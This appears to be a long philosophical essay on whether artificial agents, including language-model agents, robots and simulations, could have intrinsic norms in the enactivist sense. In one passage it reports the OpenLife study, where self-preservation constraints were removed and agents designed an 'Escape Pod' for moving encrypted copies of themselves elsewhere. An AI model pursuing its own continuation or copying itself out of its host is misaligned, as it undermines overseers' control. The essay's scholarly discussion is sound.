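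Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that no language model had yet met the conditions for agency, but that the necessary parts already existed. They found one part, individual history, in a simulated town from 2023, where characters run by a language model store their experiences and draw on them when making plans. When the town's developers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, and some of those who heard about it changed their plans for the day. They found the other part, the ability to act in the real world, in Coscientist, a 2023 system that could search the web, write code and operate laboratory equipment, but started afresh with each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining the two and letting the resulting system add to its own tools.

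The AI systems of 2026 come close to this description. An agent that keeps notes has an individual history, and one that writes code can make new tools. It is less clear that these agents form new goals, since most of the aims they adopt are steps towards the task they were given. But the octopus also looks for fish only as a step towards food. If intermediate goals like this are enough for the octopus to qualify, it is hard to see why they should not be enough for an AI agent. Critics may conclude that the threshold is too low, while supporters may conclude that some AI agents already meet it.

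The agent may also be a person and a machine together. In the earlier paper *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier argued that a language model does not write a meaningful text by itself. The user supplies the prompt, judges the result and asks for changes, so the author is a collaborative agent in which the model is a dependent part. This describes a chat well, but it fits less well when the user gives one instruction and comes back hours later.

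In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that such combined systems can meet the three conditions from 2009. When a person and a device continually influence each other during a task, she treats them as one system that forms its own boundary and acts for the sake of something it values. She accepts that the living person makes this possible. But the combined system is not itself alive, so she concludes that an agent need not be alive.

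She draws on Fred Cummins's objection to the kitten example. If an observer treats the mother and her kittens as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside that system, and the family passes the test. Similarly, a prompt comes from outside a chatbot but from inside the system made up of the chatbot and its user. Whether a system meets the interactional asymmetry condition therefore depends partly on where the observer sets the system's boundary. This is awkward for Barandiaran and colleagues, who introduced the individuality condition so that observers would not have to set it.

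Tomczyk's conclusion about life seems hasty. If the pair has norms only because one member is alive, it shows that an agent can have some nonliving parts, as a person with a pacemaker already does, but not that an agent could have no living parts. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment, but expects that an autonomous one would be functionally indistinguishable from an organism.

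### What each side would count as evidence

Two networks could have exactly the same parameters even if developers trained one and a random number generator produced the other by chance. Someone who applies Millikan's account to training would say that only the trained network has norms, and could cite the training records as evidence. Enactivists would treat the two alike, because they look at how a system is organised now. For the same reason, they would say that a bacterium assembled by chance had norms from its first moment, whereas Millikan would say that it had none.

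Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would need to observe each network in operation. They could give two copies of an agent the same instruction, let them build up different histories, and see whether they came to pursue different goals. If they did, that would count in favour of agency on Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account. It would not persuade an enactivist, who would want to know what happens when the activity stops, because an agent that is still intact after a year of doing nothing was not kept in existence by its activity.

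None of this contradicts the weak claim, which concerns only agents in the enactive sense. The rivals dispute whether that sense is the one that matters. To refute the weak claim, someone would have to find a current system whose activity renews what it depends on. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest that the agent might maintain the state of its battery, the condition of its hardware, or its learned competence.

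Competence may be the most promising of these for software. Further training can erase a network's old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an agent learned continually from its own activity, so that it kept a skill only by using it. Its skills would be precarious in a way that the fixed parameters of a released model are not. If it could also detect that a skill was weakening and practise in time to keep it, an enactivist who accepts that habits have norms would find it hard to explain why this agent had none.

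## Attempts to build machines with norms of their own

For more than twenty years, engineers have tried to build machines that have something of their own to maintain. Some must keep the activity of their neurons within limits, and others must keep a positive balance in an account. Enactivists ask what happens to such a machine when it fails, and whether someone had to decide what counts as failure.

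### Robots that rewire themselves

Di Paolo described an early attempt in *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field and Other Sensorimotor Disruptions* (2000). He simulated a robot with two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network between them. Each neuron had a normal range of activity. Its connections changed strength only when its activity left that range, and they kept changing until it returned. The idea came from Ashby, who thought that an animal whose essential variables go out of bounds will keep altering its behaviour until they come back.

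Di Paolo evolved the connections with a program that copied the best robots, with small random changes, over many generations. The best robots drove up to one light after another while keeping their neurons in range. He then swapped the left and right sensors of a successful robot, a disruption it had not evolved to handle. At first the robot steered away from lights. This pushed its neurons out of range, which changed their connections, and the robot eventually approached lights again.

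The robot's recovery resembles that of people who wear distorting goggles. It recovered because evolution had linked the two things Di Paolo selected for, so that its neurons tended to become stable only when it was approaching a light. It received no reward for reaching lights after the swap.

When its neurons left their range, Di Paolo's robot rewired itself but suffered no other consequence. Di Paolo had chosen the range, and had chosen to breed robots in which staying within it went with approaching lights. He could presumably have bred robots whose neurons settled down only in the dark. The robot detected a drift and counteracted it, much as adaptivity requires, but its existence did not depend on staying within those limits.

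In a 2003 chapter, *Organismically-Inspired Robotics*, Di Paolo suggested giving robots the ability to form habits, which might give them norms even without a metabolism. Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot follows this suggestion, but it is doubtful whether its habits respond to the danger of their own dying out.

In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned the enactive account into two requirements for engineers. As *The Problem of Meaning* summarises them, the designer must create conditions in which a system produces and sustains its own identity and could lose it, and the system must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to avoid whatever would end its viability. The first requirement rules out assembling a finished agent, because the agent has to form itself. Di Paolo's robot does something like the required regulation but nothing like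 producing its own identity. Froese, writing with Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff in 2022, conceded that the first requirement had proved difficult to meet in practice.

### The dispute over free energy

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese hoped that a theory from neuroscience could supply the mathematics for designing such agents.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that an organism lasts only if it stays within a limited set of states. A fish, for example, is unlikely to be found on land. "Surprise" is a measure of this improbability, defined as −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the sensory state s for that kind of organism. A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has about 4.6. An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible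 cause of what it senses. But it can reduce a related quantity, free energy, which is surprise plus a measure of how far the organism's implicit estimate of those causes is from the best estimate. That measure is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The organism can reduce free energy by changing its internal states to fit what it senses, or by acting so that it senses what it expects, as a hungry animal does when it eats. Friston calls the second method active inference.

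Kiverstein and his co-authors accept that the principle applies to far too many things to define an agent. When two pendulums hang from the same beam, they can start to swing in step, and a theorist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. But a pendulum cannot change its relation to its surroundings. In what they call adaptive active inference, a system compares possible sequences of actions and chooses the one it expects to leave it with the least free energy. It may explore and accept more uncertainty for a while, because what it learns will help later. Their example, from 2020 work by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, is a simulated bacterium that learned to climb a chemical gradient this way. They propose that similar models could describe how an agent maintains its habits.

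Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that Friston's free energy principle and enactivism fit together badly. One of their objections concerns how the principle defines the boundary between a system and its surroundings. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that anyone who knows their state learns nothing more about one side of the boundary by looking at the other. Several supporters treat this as a mathematical version of operational closure, with the cell membrane as the obvious example. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that a Markov blanket describes statistical relations, whereas operational closure requires processes that sustain one another. Radiation can pass straight into a cell, and a virus can get inside, without ending the cell's closure as long as its organisation survives. The membrane is also part of that organisation rather than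 its edge, because the cell's network of processes makes it and depends on it.

Their other main objection is that living things have histories. The mathematics assumes that a system has settled into a regime in which its states may vary but the probability of each state stays the same. An infant who learns to walk gains possibilities that a model of her crawling will not generate. Di Paolo and colleagues consider the two theories incompatible as they stand, because enactivists define adaptivity and sense-making in terms of such changes. They do not claim to have proved that a revised version of the principle must fail, and they do not object to researchers using the principle to analyse data.

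*The Problem of Meaning* responds to the objection about history, which Di Paolo and other critics had already raised, by proposing that an adaptive system may keep approaching settled states without staying in one. The system would then revisit the same states on average, while its past would still affect what it does. The paper acknowledges that there appear to be no formal models of this yet. It also cites a finding by Miguel Aguilera and colleagues that the mathematics holds only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, which would be awkward for a theory of agents that are supposed to drive their interactions with their surroundings.

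Even if these problems have solutions, the principle may not explain where a norm comes from. In an active inference model, the agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers, and in a simulation the modeller usually specifies those preferences. A simulated bacterium that prefers high concentrations of a chemical will find good ways of reaching them, but the mathematics does not make the chemical good for it. Friston can reply that a real organism prefers the states in which it survives. This reply is plausible, but it relies on the organism's need to keep itself going, which enactivists were already using to explain its norms.

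### Programs rewarded for staying in range

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a more direct way of giving a program needs. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced it in 2011 to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. In the version that *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses, the program has internal variables such as energy, each with a set point, and earns reward by bringing them closer to their set points:

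reward = D(now) − D(next)

D is the distance between the internal state and the set point, and the program's reward is the amount by which D falls. If the set point for energy is 10, a program that eats and goes from 6 to 8 gets a reward of 2, and one that overeats and goes from 10 to 13 loses 3. Staying at the same level earns nothing, whether that level is 10 or 2. But early rewards count for more than later ones, so a program does best by getting close to the set point soon and staying there.

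Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several ways of calculating such rewards and found that this difference worked best. Their programs learned useful behaviour starting from low-level control of a simulated body's movements. The same group's 2024 article, *Emergence of Integrated Behaviors through Direct Optimization for Homeostasis*, extended the method to larger problems, including some in which the agent had to rely on vision. The trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state.

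Whoever writes a reward function of this kind also chooses the set points. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* argues that the set points are not arbitrary, because the agent needs them to keep functioning. Its agents are also "vulnerable", meaning that an agent in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself. This is closer to precariousness than a number that only ends the simulation when it reaches zero. But in a simulation, the programmer writes both the rule that makes an agent hungry and the rule that makes a weak agent slow.

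Behavior also depended on such rules in the study's main experiment, which paired simulated agents and varied what each one received from its partner. Agents that could observe their partner's internal state did not help it, but agents did help when the program made a partner's distress worsen their own state. An agent's concern for its partner therefore depended on a connection that the researchers could add or remove. This shows that the agents were not working out for themselves what mattered to them. It does not prove that the resulting norm belongs to someone else, since evolution may have wired parents to their young in a similar way.

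*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) extends the approach to AI systems in general. Interoception is sensing the body's internal condition, such as hunger or heartbeat. The article is a review and a proposal, and it reports no new experiment. It sets four requirements that researchers could test. A system must estimate its own internal state, keep that state within bounds, adjust its learning or decisions to how uncertain it is, and change its subgoals when its internal state drifts. Displaying a battery reading on a screen is not enough, because the reading has to influence what the system does, as adaptivity also requires.

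His equation combines the system's needs with its work:

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

The internal cost rises as variables such as energy or temperature leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets the weight of that cost. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal instability, but the equation does not guarantee it. If λ is 2 and the internal cost is 5, a task worth 12 still has a net value of 2, so the system would do best to destroy itself for the task. A designer could prevent this with a cost that rises without limit, but the designer would then be deciding how much the system should value its survival.

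Candia-Rivera writes that AI systems have objectives "externally imposed by design" and no real concern about anything, and that adding artificial motives does not come close to making things matter to them. He uses words such as "meaning" only to describe how a system's internal variables guide its behaviour.

Yoshida (2018) had earlier tried to depend less on hand-written rewards. He mathematically derived a single reward from the aim of surviving, and his agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable. But the designer still had to specify when a simulated agent was dead.

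### Agents that have to pay their way

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet. Each call to the model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent with an empty budget counted as dead. The agents had no assigned task, but they could use tools, send messages, publish work and receive payments. A timer activated them at intervals. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma, a smaller Google model running locally. The report covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

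The models retain no memory between runs, so an agent's continuity depends on stored files. Background programs turn its experiences into a network of statements, from which the agent writes short texts about how to act and who it is. The system gives the model these texts at the next run, so the agent helps write the instructions for its own future behaviour. The researchers call this a limited "self-reconstructive loop".

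In an early episode, the first agent woke every five minutes, even at night, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that a threat to an agent's persistence can change how it describes itself, but not as proof that the agent has a stable identity.

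The agents had a starting balance of $600 and would run until it was gone, but none earned enough to keep running. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought a collection of sami's essays for $5, a third of a day's allowance. This was the first money that any of the agents had earned on its own.

Part of the problem was that many websites require a phone number or a test meant to keep out software. But the researchers also noticed that a model that was good at solving problems people gave it was much worse at finding the problems it needed to solve to keep itself running. A bacterium can't follow instructions, but it is reasonably good at finding food.

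The agents did become more active without prompting. The researchers counted a message on the chat service Discord as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of such messages grew until they were the majority. But in late April the researchers had deleted a default instruction in OpenClaw, the software they built on, which said that the model had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation. They told the agents instead that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabelled the two sides of each transcript from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, and the researchers say they cannot cleanly separate its emergence from the new wording. If a system starts to act as though it wants to live soon after being told that it is alive, the instruction is the simplest explanation.

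The researchers had other reasons for caution. The study had no control group, and they kept changing the system while it ran, often at the agents' request. People opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures. The agents could also find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life.

A statistical comparison of the agents' unprompted writing found almost no difference between them in early April and a clear difference by mid-May. The agents used different models from the start, so the choice of model cannot by itself explain why the difference grew. Their separate memories probably contributed. But the comparison shows only that an observer could tell the agents apart, which is also true of two coffee machines whose owners treat them differently. The enactive condition of individuality requires a system to mark itself off by its own activity.

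The agents' need for money was more real than a simulated animal's hunger, because somebody had to pay for the computing. But the researchers invented the rule that an empty budget means death. Unlike a starved bacterium, which has no copy to fall back on, an agent that ran out of money would leave its files intact, and anyone could restart it by adding money. The agents themselves designed an "Escape Pod" procedure, in which an encrypted copy of an agent would move elsewhere after the group confirmed that its host computer had failed.

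Money also does less for an agent than sugar does for a bacterium. The bacterium turns some of the sugar into more of itself, while the agent's money buys the use of a model that a company trained and maintains. Masumori and colleagues do not claim operational closure or autopoiesis, and they present the project as a way to study how an artificial system might come to sustain itself.

### A private key and a falling balance

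Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, began with the agent's individuality and added a cost of living later. His agent keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers check so that no single owner can secretly rewrite it. The agent is a small neural network whose 416 weights are all calculated by a fixed formula from its private key, a secret number also used to sign its transactions. At every step, the computer running the agent must prove that it used the weights registered at the start, which it can do without revealing them. If somebody substitutes another network, the blockchain rejects the step.

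This lets people check that the same network is still acting under the same name, which matters if they are going to trust such agents with money. The agent is further from what enactivists mean by an individual. Anyone who copies the key can reproduce the agent exactly and act as it, and in Suzuki's tests two networks with the same key never diverged. The weights are also frozen, so the basic version never learns. Suzuki says his agent is an individual only in a deliberately limited sense, and that it neither produces itself nor has a metabolic boundary.

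Suzuki then made the agent pay to continue. The program gave it an account containing 12,000,000 lamports, the smallest unit of the blockchain's currency, and took 10,000 at each step. If the balance fell to 10,000,000, the program would block any further steps. After 168 steps the agent had 10,320,000 left, enough for about 32 more. To test the limit, Suzuki drained another agent's account, and the blockchain blocked that agent from continuing.

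The 168-step run took place on a test network where the coins have no value. The operator also paid the network's own fees, and the agent would have stopped with five-sixths of its starting balance left. Suzuki had set that stopping point well above zero, partly so that the charge could never close the account.

A more serious problem for an enactivist is that the agent could not affect how long it lasted. Its balance fell at a constant rate, and nothing the network calculated could earn money or reduce the charge. Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell, by contrast, can swim towards food. Suzuki's agent has a condition for continuing but cannot regulate itself to meet it, so it lacks adaptivity.

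Another version of the agent does regulate four internal drives, for energy, temperature, novelty and reserve, each with a set point. The program adds up the squares of their distances from the set points and puts the agent to sleep when the total reaches 0.4. If the other three drives are at their set points, the agent stays awake when the fourth is 0.6 away (a total of 0.36) but sleeps when it is 0.7 away (0.49). However, the "energy" value is not connected to the money in the account, and Suzuki leaves connecting the two for later work.

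His own conclusion is close to the enactivist one. He writes that a norm is intrinsic only if the agent produces the organisation whose viability sets the norm, and that an "externally wired halt-condition" does not meet this requirement.

### Structures that dissolve when the power goes off

A program can be stopped and restarted at any later time. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) looked for a non-living system that cannot be paused this way, and chose dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas that contains tiny solid grains. The grains carry like charges, which repel, but ions and electrons keep flowing onto them. This flow changes the electric field around each grain so that it attracts others at certain distances, and the grains can then form strings and spirals. If the flow stops, the attraction disappears and the grains scatter.

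Physics determines the voltage below which a dusty plasma falls apart, so nobody has to write a rule for it. There is also no stored copy of the plasma. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that the plasma's spirals also meet a version of closure, because they channel the flow of charged particles and that flow holds them together. If that is right, the plasma comes closer to closure than a candle flame, which burns down the wick that feeds it.

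In a laboratory, the experimenter still supplies the voltage and gas that the flow depends on, and the plasma does nothing to produce either. A plant also depends on outside energy, but it builds leaves that capture light and turns them towards it. Hinrichs and colleagues point out that plasma structures rearrange themselves when conditions change, and they compare this to a bacterium changing direction. The comparison would be good if the new arrangements tended to protect the structure from the change that caused them. Rearrangement alone does not show that a structure is trying to preserve itself, since a candle flame also changes shape in a draught.

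Hinrichs and colleagues' evidence for closure is also weaker than their abstract suggests. They state there that plasmas satisfy every condition for a minimal physical kind of autonomy, but they rely on other people's experiments and made no measurements of plasma themselves. They tested their measures on two computer-generated patterns. One resembles heated fluid circulating under an outside drive, and the other maintains itself by simulated chemical reactions. They expected the self-maintaining pattern to score higher on preserving information through activity, but it scored −0.69 and the driven pattern scored +0.69. The measure of closure barely separated the two, at 0.988 and 0.948. They think they summarised each pattern by the wrong quantity, and they acknowledge that they have not measured a difference in closure.

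They do not claim that dusty plasma is alive, because it cannot pass on information to copies of itself, which they think life needs to evolve. Enactivists do not require that of an agent, but they would object that the plasma shows no sign of detecting and responding to danger to itself.

### Who wrote the limit

*Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) recommends keeping internal variables stable as an open-ended objective for artificial agents, and calls this objective an "extrinsic motivation". Enactivists would agree that it is extrinsic, because a limit that a programmer writes in is a derived norm, like the owner's standard for a coffee machine, even if the variable is called "energy" or "metabolism".

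One way to test for this is to imagine deleting the rule. Without the death rule, the OpenLife agents would have kept running for as long as somebody paid the bills. Suzuki's agent would have continued past its limit. A physical robot with a flat battery would stop whether or not its program mentioned batteries, so its need for charge does not come from its code. But the robot would be undamaged and could be recharged later, so it needs charge to work rather than to exist.

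Making a rule permanent would not make it the agent's own. In August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly gave up the power to change his programs on the blockchain, so not even he can now lower the limit at which his agent stops. The limit no longer depends on what he wants today, but it is still the one he picked, just as the terms of a will are still the dead person's even though nobody can amend them.

A defender of these projects could reply that a bacterium did not choose its limits either, since it inherited a chemistry shaped by natural selection. Enactivists can accept this, because their standard is that a system's limits must be the points at which its own processes can no longer rebuild one another, as the bacterium's are. It would not matter if a chemist had arranged those processes, as long as they then had to keep themselves going.

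A programmer's involvement therefore does not by itself make a norm derived. An engineer could in principle set up processes that depend on one another and let the limits follow from them, as the limits of the model cell follow from its reactions. But engineers usually build with parts that last. Memory chips and stored files are useful because they stay the same without maintenance. An agent made of such parts will not fall apart when it stops acting, so somebody would have to add a rule under which it counts as having fallen apart.

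## Whether a computer program could ever qualify

Engineers choose durable parts because durable parts are useful, so today's AI agents may not have to maintain themselves only because of how they were designed. The in-principle claim is stronger because it excludes every system that only runs a program, whatever the program.

People have given three arguments that no computer program could generate its own norms. The first is that a program does not make the hardware it runs on. The second is that a machine computes something only if an observer describes it as doing so. The third is that organisms, unlike programs, face problems nobody has defined in advance.

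In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger contrasts organisms with algorithms in three ways. Organisms make themselves and so have goals of their own, whereas people supply an algorithm's goals and the computer it runs on. Organisms have no separation between software and hardware. And they live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is well-defined. He concludes that current methods of AI research are extremely unlikely to produce true general intelligence, and expects that if anyone ever creates it, it will be in a biological laboratory.

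Jaeger mixes a forecast with a claim about what is possible. He calls the chance that a language model will ever achieve natural agency "almost infinitesimally small", which leaves some chance. But he also makes the in-principle claim that no purely algorithmic system is capable of true embodied agency, even inside a robot.

### A program does not make its own hardware

Jaeger's best example is the way a cell reads its genes. The enzymes that read a cell's DNA are themselves made by reading that DNA. They must also fold into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and that no gene specifies. People often compare DNA to a computer's tape and these enzymes to the machine's reading head, but nothing a program calculates builds the processor that runs it. Engineers keep program and processor separate on purpose, so that the same machine can run any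 program.

By the test that Gambarotto and Mossio apply to the water cycle, a self-maintaining system has to renew the intricate structures that channel what it does and eventually break. A program's processor is such a structure. A defender of software could reply that every system depends on something it did not make, and that a processor is perhaps part of a program's background, as carbon atoms and the laws of chemistry are part of a cell's. This comparison is weak, because the laws of chemistry do not wear out as a processor does.

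A program could help to renew the hardware it runs on. For example, a computer might run a factory that makes chips, replaces the computer's worn ones and mends its own machines. If the program stopped, the factory would decay, and eventually the computer would too. Jaeger accepts that an algorithm could escape its limits by generating its own hardware to suit its own goals. He says this would take an architecture that nobody yet knows how to design, a form of computing without the split between software and hardware, and far more adaptable materials. He doubts that anyone will manage this soon, if at all. But these are engineering obstacles, and they do not show that such a factory is impossible.

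An enactivist could call the factory an agent and still keep the in-principle claim, because the factory etches chips and repairs machines as well as running a program. The claim therefore excludes software on computers that people maintain, but not a machine whose software helps keep the machine in existence.

The claim also does not cover engineered organisms. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, quotes Mo Ebrahimkhani and Michael Levin on biobots, living machines that people design and build from cells. Ebrahimkhani and Levin see "no principled reason why future versions could not enjoy the same agency" as organisms that evolved. Enactivists can agree, since it does not matter to them who first put a system together. Biobots are evidence that a designed thing could be an agent, but not that a program could be one.

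Living material is not enough either. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe a mobile robot that Nasuto and his colleagues built with rat neurons as its controller. The neurons grew on a bed of electrodes, received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. According to Bishop and Nasuto, the system showed no sign of independent agency, because the neurons had lost the body whose needs gave their activity a purpose. Engineers had joined the neurons to the robot, and neither kept the other in existence.

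### Self-production without molecules

Someone could argue that software can qualify on any hardware, because a pattern inside a simulation might produce itself by the standards of its simulated world.

Enactivists inherited a disagreement over whether a program could qualify. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela allowed that a system could be autonomous in any domain, as long as its processes formed a closed network, but he reserved the word "autopoiesis" for systems that produce molecules. On this usage, a program might be autonomous without being autopoietic. Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that dropping the physical requirement admits trivial cases, such as stable patterns in cellular automata (grid-based systems like the Game of Life).

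The block, a very simple stable pattern in the Game of Life, consists of four live squares in a two-by-two arrangement. A live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and an empty square becomes live if exactly three are. Each square in the block has three live neighbours, so all four stay live. No square outside the block has more than two, so no new live squares appear. Each live square stays live because of the others and helps to keep them live, which fits the definition of operational closure. If someone deletes one square, the other three restore it at the next step, but if someone deletes two, the rest vanish. The block therefore has something like a limit of viability, yet hardly anyone would say that things can go badly for it.

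An enactivist can exclude the block without mentioning molecules, by requiring adaptivity. The block recovers by the same rule that keeps an intact block going, and nothing in it changes its behaviour in response to danger. But a more elaborate simulated organism could respond to danger, for example by moving towards simulated food when its reserves ran low. Requiring adaptivity therefore rules out the trivial cases but doesn't settle whether any simulated system counts. In 2005, Di Paolo left open whether artificial agency needs a metabolism.

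Some writers sympathetic to the tradition have argued that computers can be autonomous. In *Enactive Autonomy in Computational Systems* (2018), Villalobos and Dewhurst use the example of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. They argue that a physical Turing machine meets two enactive criteria for autonomy, operational closure and structural determinism (Maturana's idea that a system's own structure determines how it changes). They also suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine.

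Structural determinism is an easy condition to meet, since Maturana thought that a tape recorder meets it. Closure is harder to meet. A Turing machine's head and tape influence each other, because what the head writes depends on what it reads, and what it reads later depends on what it wrote. But they do not keep each other in existence, since the tape would still be there if the head stopped moving. The machine is therefore closed only in a weaker sense than a cell is.

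A Turing machine whose parts fell apart unless it kept computing would be precarious, and so would come closer to qualifying. But the same program could run on a second machine with durable parts, which would not be precarious. If an intrinsic norm requires precariousness, running the program cannot be what gives the first machine its norm. This seems to be the best argument for the in-principle claim, though it assumes that the precariousness has to be physical. In *Enactivism Computation and Autonomy*, Dewhurst grants that enactivists may have reasons to oppose computation that are unrelated to their requirements for autonomy.

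A defender of simulated organisms would argue that a simulated cell falls apart in its own world when it runs out of simulated food, whatever hardware it runs on. Jaeger would answer that people can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how it performs, whereas a cell has to work constantly to persist. But tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism for years and revive when they get wet. Being able to pause a simulation is therefore a poor reason to deny that anything in it is alive.

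A stronger objection is that the computer is unaffected by what happens to the simulated cell. Its chips remain intact when the cell dies, and they can store a dead cell as easily as a living one. Someone who thinks the program could qualify can reply that the atoms in a dead bacterium remain intact too, and that in both cases a pattern has ended. This reply is good if the pattern really exists in the computer and does not depend on how someone interprets the machine's states.

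### Who decides what a machine computes

Bishop and Nasuto deny that a computation exists in a machine independently of an observer. They borrow an example from Spencer and colleagues (2013), a small electronic component with two inputs and one output:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts means "true" | If 0 volts means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
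| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

An electronic component might output 5 volts when both its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts when either input is 0 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts means "true" but "or" if 0 volts means "true", although the component itself is the same in both cases. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that computation is a description people apply to physical processes, as a map describes a territory. They argue mainly against the idea that running the right program could make a machine conscious. But they also hold that a description from outside cannot give a system norms of its own, so the argument applies to agency as well.

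The example shows that a voltage does not by itself mean "true" or "false". It is less clear that the existence of a simulated organism is therefore a matter of interpretation. Someone who swapped the labels "true" and "false" throughout a computer running the Game of Life would describe every step differently, but the voltages that represent the block would still hold steady, and would still change if someone deleted two of its squares. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that larger circuits allow fewer consistent interpretations.

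Bishop and Nasuto discuss a reply from Ryota Kanai, whose slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Kanai suggests that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation, which exists whether or not anyone interprets it. Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" is a type that many systems could share, and somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. This argument is too broad, because autopoiesis is also a type of organisation. If types always needed an observer, a bacterium's self-production would need one too.

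They also answer that two systems could have the same causal organisation even though only one of them has a stake in its own future. This is closer to the real disagreement, but Kanai could ask what having a stake means, if not that a system's processes affect one another in a certain way. For an enactivist, it means that those processes have to rebuild the system, which is itself a fact about causes.

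Even if the argument from observers succeeds, it establishes less than the in-principle claim. Ron Chrisley compares a program to a McLaren in a Grand Prix. The car cannot win without a good driver and a good pit crew, but it may be an essential part of one winning combination. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes are solely responsible for the result and that the computational label adds nothing. They accept, though, that a non-biological system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious. Similarly, their argument shows at most that running a program does not make something an agent. It leaves open whether a machine running a program could be an agent for some other reason, as the self-repairing factory might be.

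Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines. About computation, protocognition and Artificial Life* (University of Sussex, 2025), also treat computation as a description, but they draw almost the opposite lesson. They argue that intelligent behaviour has to be consistent and that a computation can describe any consistent mechanism. A Watt governor, the device that regulates a steam engine, calculates nothing, but someone can write an algorithm for what it does. The same should be true of a bacterium's swimming. They call intelligent behaviour "protocognitive" when it comes from a closed, self-referring system that is not alive, such as some chemical systems and patterns in the Game of Life. They think such behaviour existed before life and made life possible.

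Critics also object to the enactivist idea of sense-making. Suppose a bacterium evaluates sugar by undergoing a change in its structure. If that change has meaning only because the bacterium evaluates it in turn, the second evaluation requires another change, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism can do the evaluating instead, the critics ask why anyone should still speak of a mind. An enactivist can accept the blind mechanism. On Di Paolo's definition, the bacterium has no separate judge inside it, and it treats a decline in sugar as bad by tumbling sooner. But this makes "evaluation" a matter of regulation, and an enactivist who wants it to involve experience needs a further argument.

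Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues leave open whether organisms also do things that no program could describe, since they think mathematics alone gives no reason to assert or exclude this. Neither answer would settle the in-principle claim. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that even a perfect computer simulation of a storm would not make anyone wet. Similarly, an organism could be fully computable without its simulation having any norms. If organisms do something uncomputable, an enactivist would still have to show that the organisms' norms depend on it.

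### Rosen's closure to efficient causation

Bishop and Nasuto rest their strongest claim on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He started from Aristotle's distinction between what undergoes a change and what brings it about, which Aristotle called the efficient cause. When an enzyme splits a sugar, the sugar is the material and the enzyme is the efficient cause. Rosen asked what makes the things that do the making:

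1. A cell's enzymes, f, turn food, a, into products, b. In symbols, f(a) = b.
2. Enzymes wear out, so the cell needs a repair process, Φ, that makes new enzymes from the products: Φ(b) = f.
3. The repair process also wears out. If another process replaced it, that process would need replacing too, and so on without end.
4. Rosen ended the series by letting the products of metabolism also renew the repair process: b(f) = Φ.

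This cell now makes all of its parts that make anything, and only its food comes from outside. This property is called closure to efficient causation. A coffee machine lacks it because people build the machine.

According to Bishop and Nasuto, Rosen and his former student Aloisius Louie proved that no mechanism can have this closure. Bishop and Nasuto report that closure is all or nothing, and infer that nobody could achieve it by adding parts one at a time.

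A system could reach closure through gradual steps even if closure itself does not come in degrees. People can form a ring by joining hands one at a time, although there is no ring until the last two join. Life presumably began in chemistry that had no closure, so some series of ordinary chemical steps must have produced closure.

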